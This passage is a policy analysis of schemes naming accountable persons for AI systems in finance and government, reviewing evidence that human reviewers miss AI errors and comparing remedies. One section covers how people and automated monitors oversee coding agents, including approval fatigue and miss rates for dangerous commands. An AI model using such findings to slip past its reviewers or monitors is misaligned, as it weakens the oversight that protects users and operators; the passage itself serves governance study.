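Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission has required licensed firms since 2017 to name a manager-in-charge for each of eight core functions, including information technology, risk management and compliance. Its November 2024 circular on generative AI language models makes senior management responsible for them throughout their use. The circular treats using them for investment advice, recommendations and research as high-risk, and in these cases a person should check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client. A busy broker might have to employ many reviewers to do these checks properly, and the manager-in-charge would need the budget for them.

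The Monetary Authority of Singapore already had guidelines on the individual accountability of senior managers when it began consulting, in November 2025, on guidelines for AI risk at all financial firms. Under the proposal, boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and each firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses. It would rate each use by its potential impact, its complexity and the firm's reliance on it. Reliance matters because the same model poses a greater risk when it settles insurance claims alone than when it suggests a figure to an experienced assessor. Breaching the guidelines would not be an offence in itself, but it could affect how the authority assesses a firm.

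The UK government publishes more about individual tools than Australia does. Under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each relevant tool. The record lists a senior responsible owner, normally by job title, so the public can find out which office is responsible for a tool if a record exists. Many departments had failed to list their AI by late 2024, according to Open Forum's *Agencies must embrace AI transparency*, and many high-risk systems that civil society groups had identified were still missing in 2025.

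The UK Ministry of Defence has separate rules in *JSP 936*, its 2024 directive on dependable AI. Its main organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers to oversee the ethical development and use of AI. The ministry's principles also require each project to establish who is responsible for the system and how people will control it throughout its life. This goes further than a register entry, because naming someone is not enough if the project team cannot describe how people will control the system.

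### The designs compared

Most of these schemes leave the power to stop a system to the organisation that uses it. The schemes with personal penalties are in finance, where an outside regulator can impose them. Government schemes tend to publish more about individual systems but rarely set a penalty for the person in charge.

| Scheme | Level of the named person | Unit of responsibility | Power to stop | Public disclosure | Personal sanction |
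|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK SMCR | Senior manager | Function or business area | Depends on the post | Public register of senior managers; statements of responsibilities not published | Fine, censure or ban |
| US federal agencies | Chief AI Officer; lower-level official accepts each risk | Agency; each high-impact use | Chief AI Officer can revoke waivers but has no explicit power to stop a system | Inventory of uses, without the name of the official who accepted the risk | None in the policy |
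| EU AI Act | Any level, if competent and trained | Each high-risk system | "Necessary" authority, left undefined | Public bodies register most listed systems, without the overseer's name | None; fines fall on organisations |
| Australia, federal policy | Accountable official; owner at any level | Agency; each use in scope | None stated for the owner | General statement on AI; register of owners not published | None in the policy |
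| Australia, FAR | Director or senior executive | Function or business area | Depends on the post | Regulators keep a register | Disqualification or loss of deferred pay |
| Canada | Assistant deputy minister; deputy head or ministers approve higher-risk systems | Each automated decision system | Approver can refuse a launch at levels 3 and 4 | Results of the impact assessment | None specific to AI |
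| Hong Kong | Manager-in-charge | Core function | Depends on the post | Firms report managers to the regulator | Reprimand, fine or ban |
| Singapore, as proposed | Board and senior managers | Firm, with an inventory of uses | Depends on the firm's controls | Inventory stays within the firm | None for breaching the guidelines alone |
| UK public-sector records | Senior responsible owner | Each published tool | None stated | Published record, normally with the owner's post | None in the standard |
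| UK defence | Responsible AI Senior Officer | AI within a defence organisation | Depends on the post | Directive is public | None specific to AI |

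## Whether the named person can control the system

All these schemes assume that someone who watches or approves an AI system can notice its mistakes and act on them. Researchers have mostly tested this on people who review individual cases. These reviewers miss many errors, though some do well when they have enough time and their own sources of information. Researchers have much less evidence on senior managers, who rarely see individual cases but decide what the system may do and how closely other people check it.

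### Evidence from before 2025

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Twenty restricted decisions made by a machine alone, 14 stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found that most research contradicted the assumption behind all three, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. People often accept wrong recommendations, and when they overrule an algorithm they often make the result worse. For example, police in London thought a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

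Green also argues that oversight rules can create a false sense of security and make vendors and policymakers less accountable for the harm their systems do. The operator may take the blame instead. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares an operator in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for an experiment, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals' jobs involve decisions that the AI Act treats as high-risk. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided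 how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well. About a third of the professionals decided alone, another third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from an AI that took both into account and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

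The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one, despite the warning. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those who used the discriminatory AI favoured men. The fair AI reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following it. They overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences. A bank that counted overrides as proof of good oversight would have rated them highly, but their overrides did not stop the discrimination.

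*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), a field study of a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, found better results. From August 2016, call workers saw a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the risk to the children in each case. In the highest-risk cases, workers needed a supervisor's approval to decide against opening an investigation. A technical fault made the tool show some wrong scores, so the researchers could check whether workers had noticed. Their data covered 11,802 referrals.

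The workers investigated 66% of all cases the tool flagged as highest-risk, but only 57% of those it flagged by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the tool had underestimated and about 30% of the others. More than half of the underestimated cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others, which supports the workers' judgement.

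This is only a partial exception to Green's conclusion, because the workers still followed more than half of the mistaken flags and many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones. But De-Arteaga and colleagues identify conditions that probably helped. The workers heard the calls themselves and could look up the family's records, which still contained the correct data, whereas the clerk at the nurse's bank had only a score and two minutes to consider it. The workers had also learned to do the job without the tool, so those who started later might not do as well.

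### People supervising language models and agents

Newer studies confirm that people miss plausible errors, but also show that AI advice can improve their decisions on average. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians made 736 decisions on dermatology questions, first alone and then with an AI system's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. After seeing the AI's answers, they corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

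The physicians were most easily misled when the AI gave a wrong answer that one of its sources seemed to support. Those who had been right at first kept their answer in only 8 of 23 such cases, compared with 23 of 25 when no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. There were few cases, but the large difference suggests that showing a bank clerk the reasons for a score could sometimes make a wrong score more convincing.

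Training does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They could consult ChatGPT about six invented patients, and those who received advice with planted errors scored significantly lower. Experience also protects people only partly. *Augmentation or erosion* recounts an earlier experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones.

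A 2026 trial in lung pathology was more encouraging. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* reports that the AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that only 12 readings met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. Pathologists, like the call workers in Allegheny County, can compare the AI's answer with their own evidence. The AI was also rarely wrong, which kept the number of harmful readings low.

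AI agents are harder to supervise because they do much of the work before anyone looks at it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent produced code that passed the automatic checks despite a hidden defect. The participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the result at four or five out of five. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no difference.

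*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing the finished output does not reliably reveal errors. But asking people to approve every step causes what Anthropic calls "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

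Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone does not prove that users were careless. Stronger evidence comes from an Anthropic test, described on the blog Hyrax, in which testers caught only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. Users may pay more attention to a few large decisions than to many small ones, but they can also reject a plan because it isn't what they wanted.

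These results may not carry over to a bank or a benefits office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most research on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial tasks. People may take more care when a mistake would hurt a real customer, but they may also be more tired and have more cases waiting. Reviewers who miss most errors can still be useful. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) cites studies in which agents performed better when people could step in than when the agents worked alone.

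### How many errors reviewers can catch

Workload limits how many errors even attentive reviewers can catch. In a hypothetical example, a large lender's AI system makes 50,000 decisions a day, and 1% of them, or 500, are wrong. Staff review a random 2% of the decisions, or 1,000 a day. That sample contains about 10 errors, so reviewers who spot 60% of errors catch six, and the other 494 go undetected. At four minutes a case, the reviews take about 67 hours a day, enough to occupy nine or ten full-time reviewers.

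The lender could instead have staff review the riskiest cases first, such as refusals that depend on old data. Suppose the lender flags 1,000 cases a day and these contain 40% of all the errors. The reviewers would then catch 120 errors in the same number of hours.

| What staff review each day | Cases | Errors among them | Errors caught | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 50,000 | 500 | 300 | 3,333 |
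| Random sample | 1,000 | 10 | 6 | 67 |
| Flagged cases | 1,000 | 200 | 120 | 67 |
| 900 flagged cases and 100 random ones from the rest | 1,000 | About 181 | About 108 | 67 |

Reviewing everything would take more than 470 people, and their catch rate would probably drop if they got as tired as Anthropic's testers.

Reviewing flagged cases catches 20 times as many errors as reviewing random ones, but only if the flags are good. If the lender flags cases in which the system is unsure, it will miss the errors that the system makes confidently, such as mistaking the nurse for a previous tenant. The other 300 errors are in cases that nobody reviews. Each day, replacing 100 flagged cases with random ones would catch about 12 fewer errors, but it would show the lender what the flags miss. Over 20 working days, the random cases would contain about 13 errors.

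### When there is no time to review

Doctors at the US health insurer Cigna apparently had far less than four minutes for each case. In 2023 ProPublica reported, based on internal documents, that they had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 20,000 hours at four minutes per case.

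At Cigna, a system called PxDx identified claims in which the treatment did not match a diagnosis on the company's list. Former employees said that doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. A Cigna doctor also signed a letter refusing to pay $350 for a patient's vitamin D test. Cigna rejected the patient's appeal but eventually paid after an independent reviewer found the test justified. Few patients pursued a denial that far, and Cigna expected only 5% to appeal.

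Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. In a fuller reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as software that matches codes, not AI or an algorithm. The company said it used PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, only after patients had received them, and that the system automatically paid the vast majority of claims it reviewed. Denials through PxDx made up less than 1% of all Cigna's claims. In its answer to a lawsuit by patients, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an algorithm.

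The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of that lawsuit go ahead. The judge had to assume at this stage that most of the allegations were true, and reasoned that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request "allegedly cannot even provide oversight". The judge also found that three of the six plaintiffs' claims had never gone through PxDx. The two sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, according to their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), and the court had scheduled a trial for November 2027.

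Whether anyone could oversee PxDx depends little on whether it counts as AI. Cigna's doctors had medical training and the formal authority to decide, and their names were on the letters, but if ProPublica's account is right, whoever wrote the list of acceptable diagnoses held the real authority.

At a conference on 21 October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, said that keeping a human in the loop to review AI was "untenable" because of cuts to resources. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that Rojas wants AI agents to do the work and report back. He would give them minimal privileges, and would let them run without a person only if the agency managed the risks well and monitored its networks continuously. An adviser at Customs and Border Protection argued at the same conference for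 keeping people in the loop.

Rojas was describing his view of IT work, and his remark does not show that the department has stopped reviewing decisions such as those about payments to farmers. His approach of limiting an agent's privileges has an advantage over a one-second review, because the limits still work when nobody is watching. But they are better at stopping an agent from deleting files than at preventing a wrong refusal, because a system that decides on benefits must be able to refuse applications.

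### Remedies for weak oversight

One proposal is to let reviewers stop a system. The experiments above did not test this, and it helps only if reviewers notice a problem. Needing a supervisor's approval did not always deter Allegheny County's call workers from rejecting the tool's advice. But when Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of their participants, the professionals did not want to challenge their employers' guidelines. Reviewers who have the right to stop a system may therefore not use it unless managers make it clear that they want it used.

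The evidence for limiting caseloads is also indirect. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Fixing a defect takes time, so the difference does not prove that giving people more time leads them to find more defects. The falling catch rate in Anthropic's test suggests that employers should also limit how many cases someone reviews without a break. Neither study indicates a safe caseload for a loan clerk.

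If an organisation cannot afford enough reviewers, it could let the system approve applications but not refuse them. Similarly, before PxDx, Cigna paid some cheap claims without review because reviewing them would have cost more. Letting the system only approve costs money and lets some bad claims through, but it protects people from refusals that nobody has properly considered.

Employers could also plant known errors among real cases to find out how many their reviewers catch. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human monitors only where they have been proven to prevent harm, and an article in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. Planting errors is a practical way to run such a test, provided the employer removes them before anyone acts on them.

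It is less clear that they keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed 28% of the hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a failure the checks had exposed, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. A reminder may therefore wear off quickly, though these numbers are too small to settle the matter.

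Reviewing only flagged cases, sometimes called review by exception, saves the most time in the lender's example, but it can miss cases that the system scores too low. Workers in the Allegheny study were best at correcting these scores, and they could do this because they handled every call. If the county had sent them only the high scores, nobody would have looked at the cases of children whose scores were too low.

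The last proposal is to have AI check AI. In Anthropic's test, an automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%, and did not get worse as the session went on. The company made this check the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. Anthropic has a commercial interest in a feature that lets its agents work longer without interruption, but the gap between 89% and 13.6% is too large to dismiss. The result may not apply to other work, because a dangerous computer command is easier to define than an unfair loan refusal, and a monitor trained on the same data as the lending system might repeat its mistakes.

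People may still notice things that an AI monitor misses. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person worked with a lead AI agent and several others on three experiments. The person caught 12% to 26% of the other agents' known errors. The agents often found problems by examining code and logs, while the person checked whether the results made physical sense. A lender could divide the work similarly, with an AI monitor checking every decision and people looking into complaints and unusual patterns.

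### What a senior manager can control

The lender's chief risk officer does not read loan files and could not catch 120 errors a day herself. In Mills's terms, she is an observer. The experiments show that assigning someone to approve the results does not by itself give her control over the system, but they do not show that she lacks it. She can decide how many reviewers there are, what they see, how long they have, and which decisions the system may make without them.

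She also needs to know how often the system is wrong. In the invented example, reviewers find six errors in a random sample of 1,000 decisions, which suggests an error rate of 0.6%. If they catch 60% of the errors that the lender plants, she can estimate the true rate as 0.6% divided by 0.6, or 1%. This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones and the reviewers seldom mark a correct decision as wrong.

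If a vendor's update doubles the error rate, the reviewers will find about 60 errors in a five-day week instead of 30. The named person can see the change and suspend the system, even though her staff still miss nearly all the individual mistakes. But suspending it does little for someone the system has already refused, who will probably need to appeal.

The named person's control over the system depends on what her staff measure. Reviewers' confidence and their rate of agreement with the system are poor measures of how well they check it. Researchers have not shown that executives are better at questioning a plausible report than programmers are at questioning plausible code. At TSB, Carlos Abarca accepted his supplier's assurances too readily.

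The clerk has much less control than the risk officer, so it would be unfair to hold both to the same standard. A clerk who catches only 60% of the errors that come before her may be doing as well as anyone could in the time available. Her employer can reasonably expect her to follow the review procedure and report patterns that worry her. If the procedure gives her too little time or information, the person who designed it should answer for most of the errors she misses.

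## Whether naming a person changes how organisations decide

A manager with the power to control an AI system may never use that power, so the effect of naming someone depends on what the organisation then does differently. Most jobs overseeing AI are too new for researchers to have measured the effect. Evidence from auditing, company accounts and equal-opportunity programmes suggests that naming someone as responsible for existing work changes little, while giving staff the time and the job of tracking a particular result seems to change more.

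### The case that naming works

The sociologist Max Weber argued that executives with a specialised goal should appoint specialists and give them authority. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, apply this idea to workplace equality. When everyone shares responsibility for a goal but it is nobody's main job, managers with sales and production targets tend to neglect it.

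That describes the bank that wrongly refused the nurse a loan. The head of credit has lending targets and the data team has files to deliver, and neither loses anything when a refusal is wrong. If the bank made one executive answer for wrongful refusals, she would have a reason to ask for complaint figures, and staff would know whom to tell about problems. She would also have a reason to reject a doubtful system. A committee can approve one without any member feeling responsible, but someone who must sign alone, and may later have to defend the decision, is more likely to ask for another test.

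Aghion and Tirole give another reason to choose one person rather than several. Superiors who share control find it harder to intervene, especially if they all have to agree, so their subordinates gain real authority.

### The case that the work stays the same

Organisations also create posts because outsiders expect them. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that a company or public body gains legitimacy by adopting the departments, job titles and procedures that its society considers proper, whether or not these improve the work. The expected structure often conflicts with what staff need to do. Organisations can avoid the conflict by "decoupling" the two, so that the post exists but the work continues as before.

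Decoupled organisations inspect little and avoid collecting awkward data, because close inspection would expose the gap between their formal structure and their actual work. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore their cure rates. A bank that has an impressive chart of AI responsibilities but doesn't count the customers it wrongly refuses would fit the pattern. This can happen without cynicism, because people inside and outside the organisation assume that its staff are doing their jobs. Meyer and Rowan think this good faith may sometimes be the best way to get people to work hard.

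Decoupling is expected mainly where results are hard to judge. For example, a bank that refuses a loan applicant never finds out whether she would have repaid.

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, made a similar argument about US civil rights law in a 1992 article, which Talking About Organizations summarises in *Organizations and Law*. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so employers had to work out what compliance meant. According to *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015), many set up equal-opportunity offices but gave them no real authority to change how managers hired and promoted people.

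Judges then began to treat the offices as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. Krieger and colleagues analysed a representative sample of federal court opinions from the 35 years after the Act passed in 1964. Employers were much more likely to win when the judge relied on the existence of such an office or policy without examining whether it was adequate. The difference was largest in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees more than conservative judges did. Some of these employers may have had stronger cases anyway, so the judges' deference may not explain the whole difference.

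The EU AI Act leaves a similar loophole because it requires overseers to have the "necessary" authority without defining it. If regulators accept an organisational chart as proof of oversight, banks will learn that they need nothing more. The PRA avoided this mistake in the TSB case by examining the evidence behind Carlos Abarca's attestation instead of relying on the bank's extensive governance.

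*Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), an article on Edelman's later book, examines when symbolic structures might be effective after all. An accountable manager's effectiveness depends largely on how much she knows compared with the people who bring her proposals.

### Who decides when the manager knows little

Aghion and Tirole's model makes this precise. A superior and a subordinate each investigate a set of possible projects. The superior finds out how good the projects are with probability *E*, and the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed superior picks the project she prefers. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves his proposal, because she could easily do worse by choosing blindly. If neither is informed, they do nothing. The chances are therefore:

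- the superior decides: *E*
- the subordinate decides in effect: (1 − *E*) × *e*
- nobody is informed: (1 − *E*) × (1 − *e*)

Suppose a bank's head of credit signs every approval and has an afternoon to choose between several loan-scoring models that the bank's model team has studied for months. If she has a 10% chance of learning enough to choose (*E* = 0.1) and the team has a 90% chance (*e* = 0.9), she decides 10% of the time and the team decides 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). In the other 9% (0.9 × 0.1), nobody knows enough to choose.

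This matters only if she and the team want different things. Suppose the best model for the bank is worth 100 and the team's favourite is worth 60 to the bank on average, perhaps because the team likes sophisticated models that are hard to check. The bank can then expect 0.1 × 100 + 0.81 × 60, or 58.6.

The head of credit could raise *E* to 0.5 by hiring an independent tester and giving up other work. But the team would then be less likely to get its way, so it would have less reason to investigate carefully. If its effort falls in proportion to its chance of not being overruled, *e* drops from 0.9 to 0.5.

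| Value to the bank of the team's favourite | She knows little (*E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9) | She learns more and the team works as hard (*E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.9) | She learns more and the team does less (*E* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 58.6 | 77 | 65 |
| 90 | 82.9 | 90.5 | 72.5 |

The bank gains from her extra checking when the favourite is worth 60, even though the team does less, but it loses when the favourite is worth 90, even before paying the tester. A manager should therefore check hardest where the other side's interests differ most from the bank's, which is often the case with an outside vendor, since it earns its money from the sale. She can expect less from checking a vendor than from checking her own staff, though, because she can refuse to buy the vendor's model but usually can't order changes to it.

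The model also casts doubt on the idea that information will flow to whoever is accountable. A subordinate who expects a well-informed superior to overrule him may prefer to withhold information from her. Aghion and Tirole show that when the two want very different things, subordinates who can make the decision themselves share more information than those who can't.

More checking makes people behave better when everyone knows in advance what counts as bad behaviour. Aghion and Tirole give the examples of embezzling from a company and cheating on taxes. In AI work, the head of credit can define some failures beforehand, such as refusing people because of a previous tenant's debts, and checking for these should make the team more careful. But choosing data and designing the model depend more on the team's initiative, which constant intervention could discourage.

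One compromise is to let the team launch a system without prior approval while the manager keeps the power to stop it later. Stopping a running system is expensive, so the manager will do it only if the harm is serious, and the team keeps most of its reasons to work hard. This suits tools that do little damage before someone notices a fault, but it is less suitable for lending, where an applicant may already have lost a car or a job by then.

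### Judging methods or judging results

A named manager might try harder to find things out because she expects questions. Psychologists have tested this many times, with mixed results. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse.

The effect of naming a person depends partly on whom that person answers to. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which professional staff from several advertising agencies joined a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress what was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. A head of credit who reports to a board that wants rapid growth may similarly talk about how fast the loan system works and leave out its wrongful refusals.

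What the audience judges also matters. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) ran a forecasting tournament for about ten months with 1,850 participants and 137 questions on world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date. They randomly assigned participants to be held accountable only for accuracy, only for their method, or equally for both. They scored method partly on habits such as updating forecasts and citing sources, and partly on how useful other forecasters found a participant's reasoning.

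The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and measured the error on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2. The error was 0.277 for people judged on accuracy, 0.330 for those judged on method and 0.297 for those judged on both. It was 0.411 for a separate group that was not held accountable. But that group was not well matched with the others and received no feedback on its results, so accountability may not explain the whole difference.

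One clear benefit of judging people on their method was that their written reasoning helped other forecasters more, probably because they had to explain themselves. Judging them on both method and results kept some of this benefit and lost little accuracy.

The UK's reasonable-steps test mostly judges managers on their method, which protects them from punishment for bad luck. But as Chang and colleagues point out, it also makes standard practice a safe choice, since a person can always say they followed it. A firm could reduce this risk by also judging the manager on a measured result, such as how many refusals prove wrong on review. About three times a month, the forecasters learned the answers to their questions, but a bank learns about its wrongful refusals only if someone looks for them.

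### Names on audits and accounts

A US rule on auditors comes close to testing the effect of naming alone. Since 31 January 2017, accounting firms have had to disclose which partner led each audit of a public company. The partners already led these audits, and the rule gave them no new powers. They still sign the audit report in the firm's name, and their own names appear in a separate form that the firm can file up to 35 days after the report.

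*What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared the same companies' audits in the last year before the rule and the first year under it. Several measures of quality had improved. To test whether the rule was the cause, the researchers added comparison groups, including companies that had already been naming their partners at shareholder meetings. Relative to these groups, the improvement disappeared on eight of nine measures, the exception being that companies recognised bad news in their accounts sooner. The study could not detect effects that take several years to appear, but the early results suggest that disclosing a name did little by itself.

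Some investors wanted audit partners to sign audit reports personally, because they expected a signature to make partners feel more responsible than an entry in a form would. The UK requires this, and researchers disagree about what it achieved. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies with similar ones in the US and other European countries before and after the change, and concluded that audits generally improved. *The facade of accountability* (2025) compared UK companies with those in four European markets that had adopted signatures earlier. It found that UK companies manipulated their reported profits more after the change, and describes the signature as largely ceremonial. The increase in manipulation was greatest in sectors where auditors were less likely to face lawsuits and depended on keeping the client.

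The two studies use different comparison groups, and neither result is strong enough to rule out the other. The later study suggests why a signature might not change how someone decides. A partner who fears losing a client more than being sued has a reason to sign and ask few questions. A bank's head of credit could be in the same position if she loses her bonus for launching a system late and nobody outside the bank examines the loan applications it refuses.

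Executives also have to vouch for their companies' accounts. In June 2002 the US financial regulator ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large firms to certify their figures by 14 August. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that summer after several accounting scandals, made certification a permanent requirement and created criminal penalties for false certificates.

Investors seem to have learned little from the first certificates. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* found that certification was a "non-event", both for firms that certified and for those that did not. However, shares in 42 bank holding companies rose by an average of 0.3% to 0.6% on the day the companies certified, perhaps because outsiders find a bank's accounts harder to assess. Share prices reflect only how investors reacted to the certificates, and an executive might have checked the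 accounts more carefully without surprising investors.

*The Sarbanes-Oxley act and mitigation of earnings management* measured discretionary accruals, the part of reported profit that depends most on managers' judgement. The 2002 order restrained firms with high discretionary accruals more than other firms, and reduced attempts to inflate profits more than attempts to understate them. These results held under one method of calculating accruals but not another. If they are right, personal certification mostly affects the firms with the most to correct. Its effect is hard to separate from other changes after the scandals, including tougher rules on companies' internal controls.

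Finance chiefs also certify figures that accountants know how to check, by tracing them back to invoices and bank statements. An executive who certifies that an AI system is fair, by contrast, needs her staff to have collected the evidence first.

### Posts that changed results

The strongest evidence in favour of naming comes from equal-opportunity programmes. Kalev and colleagues combined federal workforce data from 708 US workplaces between 1971 and 2002 with a survey of each employer's diversity measures. They compared each workplace with itself over time, which removes the effect of permanent differences between employers. The table shows how the odds that a manager belonged to each group changed after an employer adopted a measure.

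| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Affirmative action plan, usually with a responsible officer | +9% | No clear change | +4% |
| Diversity training for managers | No clear change | −7% | No clear change |

The changes were modest in absolute terms. At workplaces that appointed full-time staff, for example, white women's share of management rose from 15.7% to an estimated 17.1%. Some employers may also have appointed staff when they were becoming more committed to diversity, in which case the post would get credit for a change already under way. But the contrast with training is striking, because an employer that wanted only to look good could have adopted either. Training also worked better for white women where someone was responsible for results.

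These findings support Weber's advice to assign responsibility, but they don't show that it must belong to one person. Committees did better than full-time staff for women and about as well for black men. The results also didn't depend on personal fines like those in the UK regime. In all the arrangements, a person or group regularly checked progress. Kalev and Dobbin's later *How Firms Turn Middle Managers into Diversity Leaders* tracked more than 800 firms and again found that task forces were effective, while policies that existed mainly on paper often backfired.

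The federal government had tried to prevent posts without real power by requiring its contractors to give the officer in charge of affirmative action "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" that the job needed. Like the AI Act, however, the rule left the employer to decide how much was enough.

Time and outside scrutiny are among the better supported of these conditions. The staff in Kalev and colleagues' study worked on diversity full-time. After a government compliance review, the odds of a manager being a white woman or a black man rose by about 8%, with no clear change for black women. Krieger and colleagues likewise regard measures as effective when they set tangible goals for which the employer must answer to someone.

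Access to the board, a budget and a veto are plausible requirements, but the study did not measure them separately. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, a budget raises *E* by paying for tests, and a veto lets the manager act on the results. Access to the board matters most when the manager's superior wants the system launched. A veto without a budget could be worse than no veto, because an uninformed manager would either never use it or block projects at random.

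Data-protection law offers a model for protecting people from dismissal. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who monitors how they handle personal data. These organisations must give the officer resources and a direct line to top management, and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job. But the officer can only advise and monitor, not veto decisions. The people who oversee AI systems under the AI Act should be able to override them, but the article that creates their role gives them no comparable job protection. The caseworker who suspends a city's fraud-ranking system would need both the power to override it and protection from dismissal.

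### Side effects

Personal accountability can make people protect themselves even when this harms the organisation. During the debate on naming US audit partners, accounting firms predicted that nervous partners would order unnecessary procedures and consultations. Cunningham and colleagues found that audit fees rose by about 4% relative to fees at companies that had named their partners early, but not relative to those in another comparison group. Fees also rose in the UK, but Carcello and Li found that audits there improved, so some of the extra work may have been worthwhile.

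An organisation can discourage useless paperwork by asking for records that could reveal a fault. Someone can sign a statement that the monthly review took place even if it did not. Recording how many refusals reviewers overturned, and why, takes little longer and could lead the head of credit to suspend the system.

A manager who is personally accountable may also reject useful tools, because people will blame her for an AI system's mistakes but seldom for mistakes that continue because she turned the system down. The claim that personal liability is holding back AI in UK finance rests largely on testimony from the industry. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 8% of suitable applicants and a well-tested tool would refuse 5%. Rejecting the tool means wrongly refusing three more of every 100 suitable applicants. If she is accountable for wrongful refusals whether clerks or the tool make them, keeping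 the clerks no longer protects her from blame, and she has to justify either decision with the same figures.

Executives can shift blame to a junior colleague by making that person the owner of a system the executives still control. The UK's conduct rule on delegation limits this. Other schemes could also limit it by recording who set the budget, the deadline and the number of cases per reviewer, so that an inquiry starts with those decisions.

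Blame can also fall on whoever is most visible. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore studied US firms that had to correct their published accounts, comparing those just exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's section on internal controls with those just covered by it. The exempt firms were more likely to replace their chief executive, but no more likely to replace their finance chief, who had more to do with the accounts. Pozner and colleagues interpret the dismissals as mainly symbolic. Firing the executive responsible for AI after a scandal could be similarly symbolic and leave the faulty system in use.

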